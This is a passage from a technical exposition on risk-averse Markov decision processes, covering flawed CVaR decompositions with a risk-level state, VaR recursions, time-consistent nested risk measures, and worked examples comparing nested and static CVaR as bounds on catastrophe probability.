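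Every plan has an expected cost of 3, and paying in every round makes the total exactly 3. An operator who minimises entropic risk at any $\beta > 0$, or CVaR at any $\alpha < 1$, therefore pays in every round and reaches the catastrophic level with certainty. This case is extreme because the catastrophic level equals the expected cost, but it shows that minimising the probability of reaching that level can require gambles that a risk-averse criterion rejects.

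The same recursion gives the lowest achievable VaR, which is the smallest $z$ for which some policy keeps $P(C > z)$ at or below $\alpha$. In this example, the lowest VaR is 3 if $\alpha$ is below 0.375, and 2 if $\alpha$ is from 0.375 up to 0.75.

### The size of the table

The first section's example, with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, needed 200 one-step averages for expected cost. Suppose each step costs a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. With $n$ steps left, the table needs only the budgets from 1 to $10n$, because a smaller budget is already spent and a larger one cannot be exceeded. That makes 550 budgets per state over the ten steps, so the recursion needs 11,000 one-step averages.

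If the largest step cost is the integer $G$, the table grows by a factor of $G(T+1)/2$. Recording the same costs in cents makes the table another 100 times larger, bringing it to 1.1 million averages. Adding one binary digit to every cost can double the table, and exact threshold problems are computationally hard when costs are written in binary.

### The risk level as the extra state

Chow and colleagues tried in 2015 to avoid a state variable whose range depends on the costs. They added the current risk level $y$ to the state instead. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the appeal: the level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels works for any problem, while the accumulated total may have no bound. In costs, the proposed recursion is

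$$V_t(s,y) = \min_a \max_{y'} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{y'_{s'}}{y}\,\bigl[\,g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s',y'_{s'})\,\bigr],$$

where the adversary chooses the next levels $y'_{s'}$ between 0 and 1 so that their average under $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is $y$. For a fixed Markov policy this is the branch formula applied repeatedly, and it gives the correct CVaR. Chow and colleagues claimed that it also finds the best policy if the grid is fine enough. They expected one table to serve every starting level $\alpha$.

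Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the recursion can be wrong at any resolution. Their counterexample has one decision and $\alpha = 0.5$. Half the time the process starts in state A, where the operator can bet or abstain. The bet costs 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6, while abstaining costs nothing. Otherwise the process starts in state B and gains 10. (Gains are negative costs.)

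Since both starting states and $\alpha$ equal one half, the levels in A and B must sum to 1. If the level in A is $y$, the adversary obtains $y$ times the CVaR in A at level $y$, minus $10(1-y)$. The result depends on who moves first:

| Operator's action in A | Adversary's level in A | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain, fixed in advance | 1 | 0 |
| Bet, fixed in advance | 0.4 | 14 |
| Chosen after seeing the level | 0.6 | −4 |

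The true optimum is 0, which the operator achieves by abstaining. The recursion gives −4 because it lets her abstain when the level is below 0.6 and bet when it is above. The adversary can then do no better than to choose 0.6. But the real process has no adversary, so the operator has no level to observe before she acts, and the level that describes her worst outcomes depends on her choice.

A minimiser of cost can only benefit from moving second, so the reported value is never above the true optimum. An error in this direction is dangerous because it can make a bound on catastrophic cost false. If we add 100 to every cost in the example, so that none is negative, the recursion reports 96 and, at level 0.6, rates the two actions as equally good. If the operator abstains, inserting 96 into the CVaR bound from the first section gives $P(C \ge 100) \le 0.5 \times 96/100 = 0.48$, but the true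 probability is 0.5. The correct CVaR of 100 gives a bound of 0.5, which holds.

Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the recursion, including an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that nobody noticed the error because the decomposition does work for evaluating a fixed policy.

### Why VaR escapes the problem

Ni and Lai proposed a similar decomposition in 2022 for EVaR, the entropic upper bound on CVaR, but it fails even when the policy is fixed. If a fair coin decides whether the cost is 0 or 1, and $\alpha = 0.75$, the EVaR is about 0.86, but the decomposition gives 0.67, which is the CVaR. Hau and colleagues derive a corrected version for evaluating a fixed policy, but it still fails for optimisation, for the same reason as with CVaR.

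For VaR the risk level does work as an extra state. The total exceeds $z$ with probability at most $\alpha$ exactly when one can divide $\alpha$ among the branches so that no branch exceeds $z$ with more than its allotted probability. Therefore

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{y}\ \max_s\ \mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}(C \mid s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s p_s\,y_s \le \alpha,\quad 0 \le y_s \le 1.$$

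A branch with level 1 may exceed any $z$, so it drops out of the maximum. The important difference from CVaR is that $y$ is now chosen to minimise. The operator herself divides the permitted probability of exceeding $z$ at the same time as she chooses her actions, and two minimisations can be swapped without changing the result.

In the earlier VaR example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, one side of the coin costs 2, and the ordinary recursion wrongly selected the gamble after the other. Here the operator assigns the entire 0.5 to the side that costs 2, because no decision can change that cost. That leaves level 0 for the other side, where she makes her decision. At level 0, only the worst case matters. The gamble's worst case is 2 and the payment's is 1.5, so she correctly pays.

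Li, Zhong and Brandeau had published a nearly identical recursion, but Hau and colleagues found that it did not distinguish correctly between the lower and upper quantiles. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median, so the lower median is 0 and the upper median is 1. The correction replaces a weak inequality with a strict one in the constraint on the levels, and it matters whenever the distribution gives a single value positive probability.

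### The evaluation gap

The counterexample shows that the CVaR recursion can return a wrong value, but its two actions tie at the reported level. Hau and colleagues give a second example where the recursion clearly selects the wrong action. State B now gains 200. In state A the operator can abstain at no cost, take a moderate bet that costs 100 or gains 400 with equal probability, or take a larger bet. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the moderate bet is best, with a CVaR of −50. The recursion returns −100 and selects abstaining or the larger bet, though both have a true CVaR of 0. Raising the payoff of the larger bet can make the loss from this mistake arbitrarily large, and similar mistakes can occur at any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

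Godbout and Durand trace the failure to how the recursion evaluates policies that react to the risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the difference between the value the recursion gives such a policy and the true CVaR of the behaviour it produces. When outcomes are expressed as costs, the recursion's value never exceeds the true CVaR.

In the second example, the recursion's policy abstains in A at levels up to 0.5 and takes the larger bet above that. The adversary's best response is to leave the level at 0.5, so the operator abstains and the reported value is the average of 0 and −200, or −100. The worst half of her trajectories is actually the whole of branch A, where the average cost is 0, so the reported value is 100 too low. The recursion cannot represent this worst half because the adversary would have to raise the level in A to 1 to mark the whole branch, and at that level the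 policy switches to the larger bet.

Godbout and Durand turn this into an exact condition. The gap is zero if and only if, for some choice of the worst trajectories, one can assign a risk level to every partial history so that

- the level starts at $\alpha$ and ends at $\alpha$ times the adversary's weight on the full trajectory;
- at each step, the next levels average to the current one;
- the policy, given the assigned level, takes the action it actually took.

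A Markov policy does not depend on the level, so it always meets the last requirement and has no gap. Some policies that depend on the level also have no gap. For example, the policy that takes the moderate bet at levels of 0.5 and above and abstains at lower levels has a reported and a true CVaR of −50, which is optimal. This policy was available to the recursion, but minimising the reported value favours policies whose risk the recursion underestimates. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a version without a gap.

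They also prove that no change to the algorithm could make it produce one policy that is best for all starting levels. In the same example, abstaining is best at $\alpha = 0.25$, the moderate bet at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the larger bet at $\alpha = 0.75$. Under each of these policies, the risk level on arrival in A is 0.5, so a policy that depends only on the state and the risk level would have to act the same way in all three cases.

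Godbout and Durand therefore recommend a separate policy for each starting level, and describe the method of Bäuerle and Ott as limited in the same way. This is too pessimistic for a finite horizon, where one backward pass over all budgets gives an optimal policy for every $\alpha$. Only the starting budget differs, because the table $F_t(s,b)$ does not depend on $\alpha$, which enters only in the final search over $w$. In the example, the best starting budget is 0 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and −200 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the two actions belong to different table entries and do not conflict.

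### When the memory is cheap

An exact answer therefore requires a record of past cost. Sometimes the original state already contains it. Models of bankruptcy usually include the current balance, and models of vehicles the remaining fuel. If the catastrophe is running out of either, the ordinary recursion can compute its probability without adding anything to the state.

The memory is also small if the catastrophic level is only a few units of cost. Suppose each failure costs 1 and five failures are catastrophic. The operator needs only the budgets 1 to 5, so the table is at most five times as large, whether the process runs for 100 steps or 10,000.

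If costs are irregular, an operator who can accept a small error may round each nonnegative step cost up to a multiple of $\delta$ and solve the threshold problem for the rounded costs. The true total never exceeds the rounded total, so the computed probability is an upper bound on $P(C \ge c)$ for the resulting policy. Rounding adds less than $T\delta$ to any total, so the computed probability is also no higher than the lowest achievable probability of exceeding $c - T\delta$. With 100 steps and $\delta = c/10{,}000$, rounding shifts the catastrophic level by at most 1 per cent, and the table needs at most 10,000 budgets per state. This is practical for a model with a few hundred states, but not for one whose original states already fill the computer's memory.

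## Nested Markov risk measures

If tracking past cost makes the table too large, an operator can change the criterion instead. A nested risk measure applies a one-step risk measure, usually CVaR or another coherent one, at each step from the last back to the first.

### Worth 60 tomorrow, 48 today

Let $\rho_t(C)$ be the risk that an operator assigns to a cost $C$ at time $t$, given what has happened so far. Her risk measures are time-consistent if, for all costs $X$ and $Y$,

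$$\rho_{t+1}(X) \ge \rho_{t+1}(Y)\ \text{in every state} \;\Longrightarrow\; \rho_t(X) \ge \rho_t(Y).$$

Iancu and colleagues show how a static measure can violate this, with an example adapted from Roorda and co-authors. A process makes two moves, each up with probability $p$ and down otherwise. The operator knows only that $p$ is either 0.4 or 0.6, and she values a cost at the higher of the two expected costs. The cost $X$ is 100 if the two moves differ and 0 if they are the same:

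```
               +-- up ----> 0
      +-- up --+
      |        +-- down --> 100
start +
      |        +-- up ----> 100
      +- down -+
               +-- down --> 0
```

After a move up, she pays if the next move is down, so the worse value of $p$ is 0.4 and she values $X$ at 60. After a move down, she pays if the next move is up, so the worse value is 0.6 and she again values $X$ at 60. At the start, the two moves differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.48 for both values of $p$, so she values $X$ at 48.

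She therefore prefers $X$ to a sure cost of 50 today, although she knows that tomorrow she will prefer the sure cost, whatever the outcome of the first move. If an insurer offers to take over $X$ for 50, she will refuse today and then pay 59 for the same cover tomorrow.

The reversal occurs because tomorrow's two values of 60 are computed with different values of $p$, while today's value must be computed with a single one. A time-consistent operator would also value $X$ at 60 today, but that is not obviously better. If $p$ is one unknown number, no possible model gives $X$ an expected cost above 48. An expected cost of 60 requires $p$ to be 0.4 after a move up and 0.6 after a move down.

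### Why consistent measures are compositions

Any time-consistent measure is a chain of one-step measures. The proof is short if a cost of 0 has risk 0 and adding a known amount to a cost adds that amount to its risk. Let $R = \rho_{t+1}(C)$ be tomorrow's risk value of $C$. The operator will know $R$ tomorrow, so $\rho_{t+1}(R) = R$. The costs $C$ and $R$ therefore have equal risk in every state tomorrow. Applying time consistency in both directions gives

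$$\rho_t(C) = \rho_t\bigl(\rho_{t+1}(C)\bigr).$$

Repeating this step until the end, and moving each step cost out of the measures that apply after it is known, gives

$$\rho_0(C) = \rho_0\Bigl(g_0 + \rho_1\bigl(g_1 + \cdots + \rho_{T-1}(g_{T-1})\cdots\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Each measure in this chain acts only on an amount that the operator will know one step later. Conversely, every chain of monotone one-step measures is time-consistent, because higher values tomorrow cannot produce a lower value today. Ruszczyński (2014), in *Dynamic Risk-Averse Optimization*, states the theorem for streams of costs, where time consistency is a condition on pairs of streams that are identical up to some date.

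### The Markov condition

This theorem alone does not give a recursion on the original states, because a one-step measure may depend on the whole history. For example, an operator might apply CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$ until the first failure and with $\alpha = 0.05$ afterwards. Her preferences are time-consistent, but the recursion needs a state that records whether a failure has occurred.

Ruszczyński removed this dependence in 2010. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) restates his construction for slightly more general costs. The construction is based on a risk transition mapping $\sigma(v, s, p)$, where the function $v$ gives a cost for each possible next state, $s$ is the current state, and $p$ gives the probabilities of the next states. For fixed $s$ and $p$, the mapping must be a coherent risk measure of $v$. A family of one-step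 measures is a Markov risk measure if a single mapping of this kind produces all of them, so that the past matters only through the current state.

The mapping must also be law invariant, meaning that its value depends on $v$ and $p$ only through the distribution of the one-step cost. *Process-Based Risk Measures for Observable and Partially Observable Discrete-Time Controlled Systems* (Fan and Ruszczyński, 2014) derives this property from a stronger form of time consistency. This form compares the distributions of tomorrow's risk values, whereas ordinary time consistency compares the values state by state. Two costs whose risk values tomorrow have the same distribution must therefore have the same risk today.

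With a Markov risk measure, the Bellman equation is

$$V_t(s) = \min_a\ \sigma\bigl(g(s,a,\cdot) + V_{t+1},\ s,\ p(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr), \qquad V_T(s) = 0.$$

The backward induction used for entropic risk works here too, because $\sigma$ is monotone and does not depend on the history. Some Markov policy is therefore at least as good as every other deterministic policy.

### CVaR and mean-semideviation at each step

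Two risk transition mappings are especially common. The first applies CVaR to the next step:

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \min_w \Bigl\{\,w + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s') - w\bigr)^+\Bigr\}.$$

The second adds a penalty for exceeding the mean. Let $\mu_a$ be the expected value of $g + V_{t+1}$ under action $a$, and let $\kappa$ be a number between 0 and 1. Then

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Bigl\{\,\mu_a + \kappa \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s') - \mu_a\bigr)^+\Bigr\}.$$

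The sum is the upper semideviation, the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean, with outcomes below the mean counted as zero. Çavuş and Ruszczyński let $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ depend on the state, so an operator can be more cautious in some states than in others.

In this example of one backward step, a machine will next be sound, worn or broken, and the values already computed for these states are 2, 6 and 30. Running the machine costs 1 and leads to the three states with probabilities 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Overhauling it costs 5 and leads to them with probabilities 0.95, 0.05 and 0.

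Running the machine therefore has a total of 3, 7 or 31. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 4 per cent in which the machine breaks and another 6 per cent in which it is worn, so the CVaR is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 31 + 0.06 \times 7}{0.1} = 16.6.$$

The overhaul has a total of 7 or 11, and its CVaR is $(0.05 \times 11 + 0.05 \times 7)/0.1 = 9$. The recursion selects the overhaul and stores the value 9. With the same next values, the criteria compare as follows:

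| Action | Mean | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Mean-semideviation, $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 4.76 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Overhaul | 7.20 | 9.0 | 7.39 |

Running the machine remains optimal under mean-semideviation even at the highest permitted $\kappa$. For a nonnegative cost, the semideviation never exceeds the mean, so a single step of this measure gives at most twice the expected cost, however rare and severe the worst outcome is. It is therefore a weak choice for an operator who mainly fears a rare catastrophe.

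It can also make a randomised policy strictly better than every deterministic one, as Çavuş and Ruszczyński show in the March 2012 version of their paper. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and an operator has two actions. One costs 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for a value of 9.6. The other costs 16 with probability 0.1 and 8 otherwise, for a value of 9.52. If the operator chooses between them with a fair coin, and the measure covers the toss as well as the outcome, the value falls to 9.42. The toss moves the mean to 8.4, which is closer to the first action's frequent cost of 10 and above the second action's frequent cost of 8. Randomising has no such benefit under nested CVaR. CVaR is a minimum of expectations over $w$, so the CVaR of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the separate CVaRs.

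### Value iteration and policy iteration

With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ and no last step, the equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min_a\ \sigma\bigl(g(s,a,\cdot) + \gamma V,\ s,\ p(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr).$$

Coherent risk measures scale with the cost, so $\rho(\gamma Z) = \gamma\rho(Z)$ and discounting does not change the attitude to risk. The solution of the Bellman equation is therefore exactly the nested risk of the discounted total cost, whereas the entropic recursion with fixed β gives only an upper bound on the entropic risk of that cost.

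Value iteration, which repeatedly substitutes the latest guess for $V$ into the recursion to get the next one, converges for the same reason as the fixed-β recursion. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes reduce the initial error by a factor of 100. Some stationary policy is again optimal among deterministic policies. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) derives a Bellman equation and the same contraction for general state spaces and unbounded costs from axioms for the one-step measure.

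Policy iteration alternates between computing the value $V$ of the current policy and choosing better actions given that value. For expected cost, computing $V$ means solving a system of linear equations. Here $V$ also appears inside the risk measure, so the system is nonlinear and has kinks wherever the order of the next states' values changes.

A version of Newton's method solves for $V$. It starts with a guess for $V$, finds the distorted probabilities that attain the risk value in each state, solves the linear system given by those probabilities to get a new $V$, and repeats. For nested CVaR, this ends after finitely many rounds because there are only finitely many extreme distortions.

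### An adversary with a new budget in every state

The distorted probabilities come from the dual form. Since each one-step measure is coherent, it equals the worst expected cost over a set $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ of alternative transition laws, and the recursion becomes

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bigl[\,g(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\bigr].$$

For CVaR, $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ contains every distribution $q$ with $q(s') \le p(s' \mid s,a)/\alpha$. If the operator runs the machine in the example, the adversary changes the probabilities of sound, worn and broken from 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Under mean-semideviation with $\kappa = 1$, the adversary can change them only to 0.64, 0.288 and 0.072.

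This is a robust MDP, in which the operator knows only a set of transition laws that contains the true one, and prepares for the worst law in the set. The adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, a property called rectangularity. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, note that robust MDPs need rectangularity to have Bellman equations. The example with two moves lacks this property because the adversary must use the same $p$ after either first move. If it can choose $p$ separately in each state, the value at the start rises from 48 to 60 and the inconsistency disappears.

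Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a more general adversary, who may choose any distribution that gives zero probability to every event the model does, but incurs a penalty for departing from the model. CVaR is the case where the penalty is zero if the adversary multiplies no probability by more than $1/\alpha$, and infinite otherwise. Nested entropic risk, which equals static entropic risk, uses the KL penalty.

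Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole trajectory by at most $1/\alpha$, while under nested CVaR it can apply a new factor of up to $1/\alpha$ at every step, regardless of how much it has already distorted the trajectory. For the pump from the first section with $\alpha = 0.05$, the cap at each step is 20. The wear and the later failure each have probability 0.1, so the adversary can make both certain. Running the worn pump therefore has a nested CVaR of 10, its worst possible cost.

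Giving the adversary a new budget at each step has an even larger effect when the process has no fixed end and no discounting. Suppose each step costs 1 and the process stops after each step with probability 0.5. For any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, the adversary can make the process continue forever, so the nested CVaR is infinite although the mean is only 2. In general, the nested CVaR is finite only if the probability of continuing is below $\alpha$. Mean-semideviation with $\kappa = 1$ gives $1/q^2$ for a stopping probability of $q > 0$, which is always finite but reaches 10,000 at $q = 0.01$, where the mean is 100.

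Çavuş and Ruszczyński call a system risk-transient if its nested risk remains finite over an infinite horizon. They derive conditions for this by assigning to each state the whole set of laws available to the adversary. One of their applications is deciding when to transplant a liver from a living donor, based on an earlier model that assumed a risk-neutral patient. Çavuş and Ruszczyński report that the model's own creators called this assumption unrealistic.

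### Protection against model error

Nested CVaR is an upper bound on the true expected total cost if, in every state, the true probability of each transition is at most $1/\alpha$ times the modelled one. This follows from the robust reading, because the true law is then one of the adversary's options. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a transition may be up to ten times as likely as the operator believes. The guarantee holds even if the true law changes over time or depends on the history, but it does not cover transitions that have probability zero in the model.

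Whether this is the right kind of protection depends on the source of the error. A pump's true failure rate may be unknown, but it probably doesn't change from day to day. Protecting against an adversary who can change the rate at every visit means preparing for many situations that cannot occur, which makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

Benyamine and colleagues show the computational reason for accepting it. They consider an operator who has several candidate models and wants the policy with the best average return across them. Finding this policy is NP-hard if one candidate is true throughout, but dynamic programming finds it efficiently if a new model is drawn at every step.

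### What a nested value measures

The main practical argument for nested measures is that re-solving the problem partway through never gives the operator a reason to change her original plan, because the same table determines her action today and in every later state. Unlike with static CVaR, she doesn't have to commit to a target, and the table is no larger than the one for expected cost.

However, as the earlier example of two successive coins showed, the value is generally not law invariant, even though each one-step measure is. If a modeller described the pump's gamble as a single step that costs 10 with probability 0.01, its nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ would be 2 instead of 10. The value therefore depends on when information arrives, and an $\alpha$ chosen for a daily model may mean something different in an hourly one.

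This makes the measures hard to specify. Haskell and colleagues note that an operator must choose a one-step measure for every period and state, and they cite the argument that the resulting composition does not match what decision-makers mean by risk over time. Managers who spoke to Iancu and colleagues suspected that nested values would be too conservative, since a quantile of quantiles is an extreme value of already extreme values. Their suspicion is reasonable for the pump, but one example cannot show that it holds in general.

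Giving up law invariance may be unavoidable, though. Benyamine and colleagues treat the transition law as random and apply a risk measure to the expected discounted return, which varies with the law. They prove that, under mild conditions, the worst case, the best case and the mean are the only law-invariant measures compatible with dynamic programming in this setting. Entropic risk is excluded, presumably because discounting would require a new parameter at every step. They name three alternatives: enlarging the state, optimising the policy by gradient descent on the returns instead of dynamic programming, or giving up law invariance, for example with nested measures.

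In *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, Feinberg and Ding (2022) combine an enlarged state with time consistency. In the March 2026 version, they study the robust MDP behind the recursion of Chow and colleagues, in which the adversary carries its remaining budget forward instead of receiving a new one. They acknowledge that value iteration on this MDP gives only a lower bound on the smallest achievable static CVaR, so they define a separate, time-consistent objective, dynamically augmented CVaR, and give an algorithm to optimise it.

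## What a nested risk value says about the total-cost tail

Nested CVaR can be far above the static CVaR at the same level, but it can also be below it. Huang, Iancu and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Dynamic Inconsistency for Distortion Risk Measures*, report that practitioners often believe, as the managers suspected, that nesting is too conservative, and show that this belief is false. If the nested value were never below the static CVaR, an operator who fears catastrophe could compute it on the original states and substitute it for the static CVaR in the bound $P(C \ge c) \le \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)/c$, and the bound would still hold. Because the nested value can be lower, this substitution does not guarantee a valid bound.

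### Two valves and a ship

Suppose a plant loses 100 only if its main valve fails and then the backup valve fails too, each with probability 0.1. The loss has probability 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of this 1 per cent and another 9 per cent with no loss, so the static CVaR is $0.01 \times 100/0.1 = 10$.

The nested CVaR is 100, the same as if the loss were certain. Once the main valve has failed, failure of the backup makes up the entire worst tenth of possible outcomes, so the value in that state is 100. The plant has a probability of 0.1 of reaching that state, so that state makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes at the start, and the value there is also 100.

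Adding safeguards widens the gap between the nested and static CVaR. With six valves in a row, the loss has a probability of one in a million and the static CVaR is 0.001, but the nested CVaR is still 100. Huang and colleagues show that over $T$ steps, the nested CVaR of a nonnegative cost is at most $\alpha^{-(T-1)}$ times the static one. The chain of valves reaches this limit.

Suppose a ship meets a storm with probability 0.04 and always sinks if it does. In calm weather, it hits a rock and sinks with probability 1/24. The probability of sinking is $0.04 + 0.96/24 = 0.08$. Let the cost be 1 if the ship sinks and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the static CVaR is $0.08/0.1 = 0.8$.

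For the nested CVaR, the value after a storm is 1 and the value in calm weather is $(1/24)/0.1 \approx 0.417$. From the start, the worst tenth consists of the storm and another 6 per cent of calm weather, so the value is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 1 + 0.06 \times 0.417}{0.1} = 0.65.$$

With $c = 1$, the CVaR bound turns the static value of 0.8 into 0.08, which is the true probability. If the operator inserts the nested value instead, she gets 0.065, which is below the true probability and so isn't an upper bound.

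If sinking the ship also costs 100, the two ventures compare as follows:

| Venture | Probability of losing 100 | Static CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Nested CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with two valves | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| Ship | 0.08 | 80 | 65 |

An operator who minimises nested CVaR chooses the ship, which is eight times as likely to produce the same loss.

The effect in the ship example also occurs with a steady hazard. Suppose a process runs for up to 100 steps, each with probability 0.001 of a catastrophe that ends it. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the static CVaR of the indicator is 0.95. In the nested recursion, each step multiplies the distance between the value and 1 by $1 - 0.001/0.1 = 0.99$, so the nested CVaR is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Multiplying this by $\alpha$ gives 0.063, which is a third lower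 than the actual probability of catastrophe.

Huang and colleagues also give an example where the nested and static CVaR have opposite signs. The first move is up or down with equal probability, and three equally likely outcomes follow. They cost 10, −12 or −14 after a move up, and 20, −22 or −22 after a move down. At $\alpha = 2/3$ the CVaR after either move is −1, so the nested CVaR is −1, but the static CVaR is 1. A regulator who accepts any position with a risk of zero or less would accept this one under the nested measure and reject it under the static one.

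Two total costs with the same tail can also have different nested values, because nested measures are generally not law invariant. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* shows that, on finite scenario trees, the expectation and the worst case are the only compositions of law-invariant coherent measures that are themselves law invariant.

### Why a new budget at every step can be worth less

The ship's nested value is lower than its static value, even though the nested adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 10 at each of two steps, and so by up to 100 along a trajectory, while the static adversary can multiply them by at most 10 over the whole trajectory.

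But the static adversary may apply its factor of 10 unevenly across steps. It raises the probability of a storm from 0.04 to 0.4, which lowers the probability of calm weather from 0.96 to 0.6, a factor of 0.625. In calm weather, it then raises the probability of hitting a rock from 1/24 to 2/3, a factor of 16. The trajectory through calm weather to the rock stays within the cap because 0.625 × 16 = 10. The nested adversary can raise the probability of a rock only to 10/24, because its cap of 10 applies to each step separately. If it makes a branch less likely, it can't compensate by exceeding the cap inside that branch, as the static adversary does.

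The same comparison shows when a nested value is sure to be the lower one. Let the nested measure use CVaR at level $\varepsilon_1$ in the first step, $\varepsilon_2$ in the second, and so on. Its adversary can multiply the probability of a trajectory by at most $1/(\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \cdots \varepsilon_T)$. If

$$\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_2 \cdots \varepsilon_T \ge \varepsilon,$$

this factor is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so the static adversary at level $\varepsilon$ could make every one of the same changes. The nested value is then at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)$ for every cost.

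If the product is below $\varepsilon$, the nested adversary can increase some trajectory's probability by more than the static cap allows, and a cost that occurs only on that trajectory has a higher nested value than static value. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, provided that the adversary can use its full factor at every step. Huang and colleagues ensure this by assuming equally likely branches and levels no lower than the probability of a branch. Without such an assumption, the condition is no longer necessary. For example, the adversary can at most double the probability of one side of a fair coin, so a level of 0.01 has the same effect on a coin toss as a level of 0.5.

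Nested CVaR at level 0.1 over two steps is thus a lower bound on static CVaR at level 0.01, but not in general at level 0.1. For the two valves, the nested CVaR and the static CVaR at level 0.01 are both 100. Over 100 steps, a nested CVaR with equal levels needs a level of about 0.97 at every step to never exceed the static CVaR at level 0.05, which is close to taking plain averages. Applying CVaR at level $\varepsilon$ in one step and expectations in all the others also satisfies the condition. Iancu and colleagues find that this kind of mixture always gives a lower bound, whichever step uses the risk measure.

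### The price of a guaranteed upper bound

An operator who wants a guarantee needs the opposite inequality, with the nested value at least as large as the static risk of the total cost. For this, the nested adversary must be able to do, at every point, whatever the static adversary could do there.

In the theorem's scenario tree, each node stands for one complete history, and $\pi$ is the model's probability of reaching a given node. The static adversary at level $\varepsilon$ can place a total probability of at most $(1-\pi)/\varepsilon$ outside that node's history. If $\pi \le 1 - \varepsilon$, this bound is at least 1, so the adversary can put practically all of its probability elsewhere and the tiny remainder on the worst outcome within the history. Given that the history occurs, the worst outcome is then certain. A nested measure that is never below the static CVaR must allow for this,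 so it has to use the worst case at such a node.

If $\pi > 1 - \varepsilon$, the adversary has to leave at least $1 - (1-\pi)/\varepsilon$ inside the history. Given the history, it can then multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $\pi/(\pi - 1 + \varepsilon)$. A one-step CVaR allows exactly this factor if its level is

$$\gamma = \frac{\pi - 1 + \varepsilon}{\pi}.$$

At the start $\pi = 1$, so the formula gives $\gamma = \varepsilon$. For the ship at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, calm weather has $\pi = 0.96$, so $\gamma = 0.06/0.96 = 1/16$. This allows the factor of 16 that the static adversary used. The value in calm weather rises to 2/3, and the value at the start becomes $(0.04 + 0.06 \times 2/3)/0.1 = 0.8$, which equals the static CVaR.

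Huang and colleagues prove that this is the tightest upper bound on static CVaR among all time-consistent coherent measures. Under such a measure, the adversary can combine any choice permitted at one node with any choice permitted at another. If the permitted choices at each node include everything the static adversary could do there, the adversary can also use combinations that exceed the static budget. In the two-valve plant, the bound is 100, ten times the static CVaR.

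This bound is rarely of much use, because few histories keep a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ for long. If the process starts with a fair coin toss, for example, both branches have probability 0.5, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the measure is the worst case from the second step on. The levels also depend on the probability of the whole history, which in an MDP depends on the operator's earlier actions, so the bound doesn't restore a recursion on the original states either.

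The level $\gamma$ never rises along a history, so a guaranteed upper bound has to become more cautious as time passes. Caution at the beginning does not replace it. Iancu and colleagues show that taking the worst case in the last step and the static measure before it always gives an upper bound, while taking the worst case first may not. Suppose that two branches are equally likely. In one the cost is 1 with probability 0.2, in the other it is 0.4 with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing is due. At $\alpha = 0.5$ each branch has a CVaR of 0.4, so the worst branch also has a value of 0.4, but the static CVaR is 0.44. (The probabilities that Huang and colleagues print for this example sum to 1.1, and lowering one of them by 0.1 gives the version here.)

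An operator can also multiply a nested lower bound by a safety factor. In a tree with two steps and ten equally likely branches at each step, the static CVaR at level 0.04 is the average of the four worst outcomes out of 100. The best nested lower bound on it uses level $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ at both steps. For nonnegative costs, the static CVaR is at most twice this lower bound, so doubling the lower bound gives an upper bound on the static CVaR and, through it, on $P(C \ge c)$. The tightest nested upper bound is less accurate here, since it can be four times the static value.

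*Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures* (Xin and Shapiro, 2012) also studies lower and upper bounds for nested CVaR. The factor is hard to find for a long process. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe takes time of order $N^{T^2}$ for $N$ branches and $T$ steps, which is $2^{100}$ for two branches and ten steps.

### What the value does prove

One guarantee survives for almost every nested measure in use. If a nonnegative cost reaches $c$ with probability $p$, this event alone contributes at least $pc$ to the mean, so $p$ is at most the mean divided by $c$. This is Markov's inequality. Let $V$ be the nested value of the total cost. If every one-step measure is at least the one-step mean, then by the tower property $V$ is at least the mean of the total, and

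$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{E[C]}{c} \le \frac{V}{c}.$$

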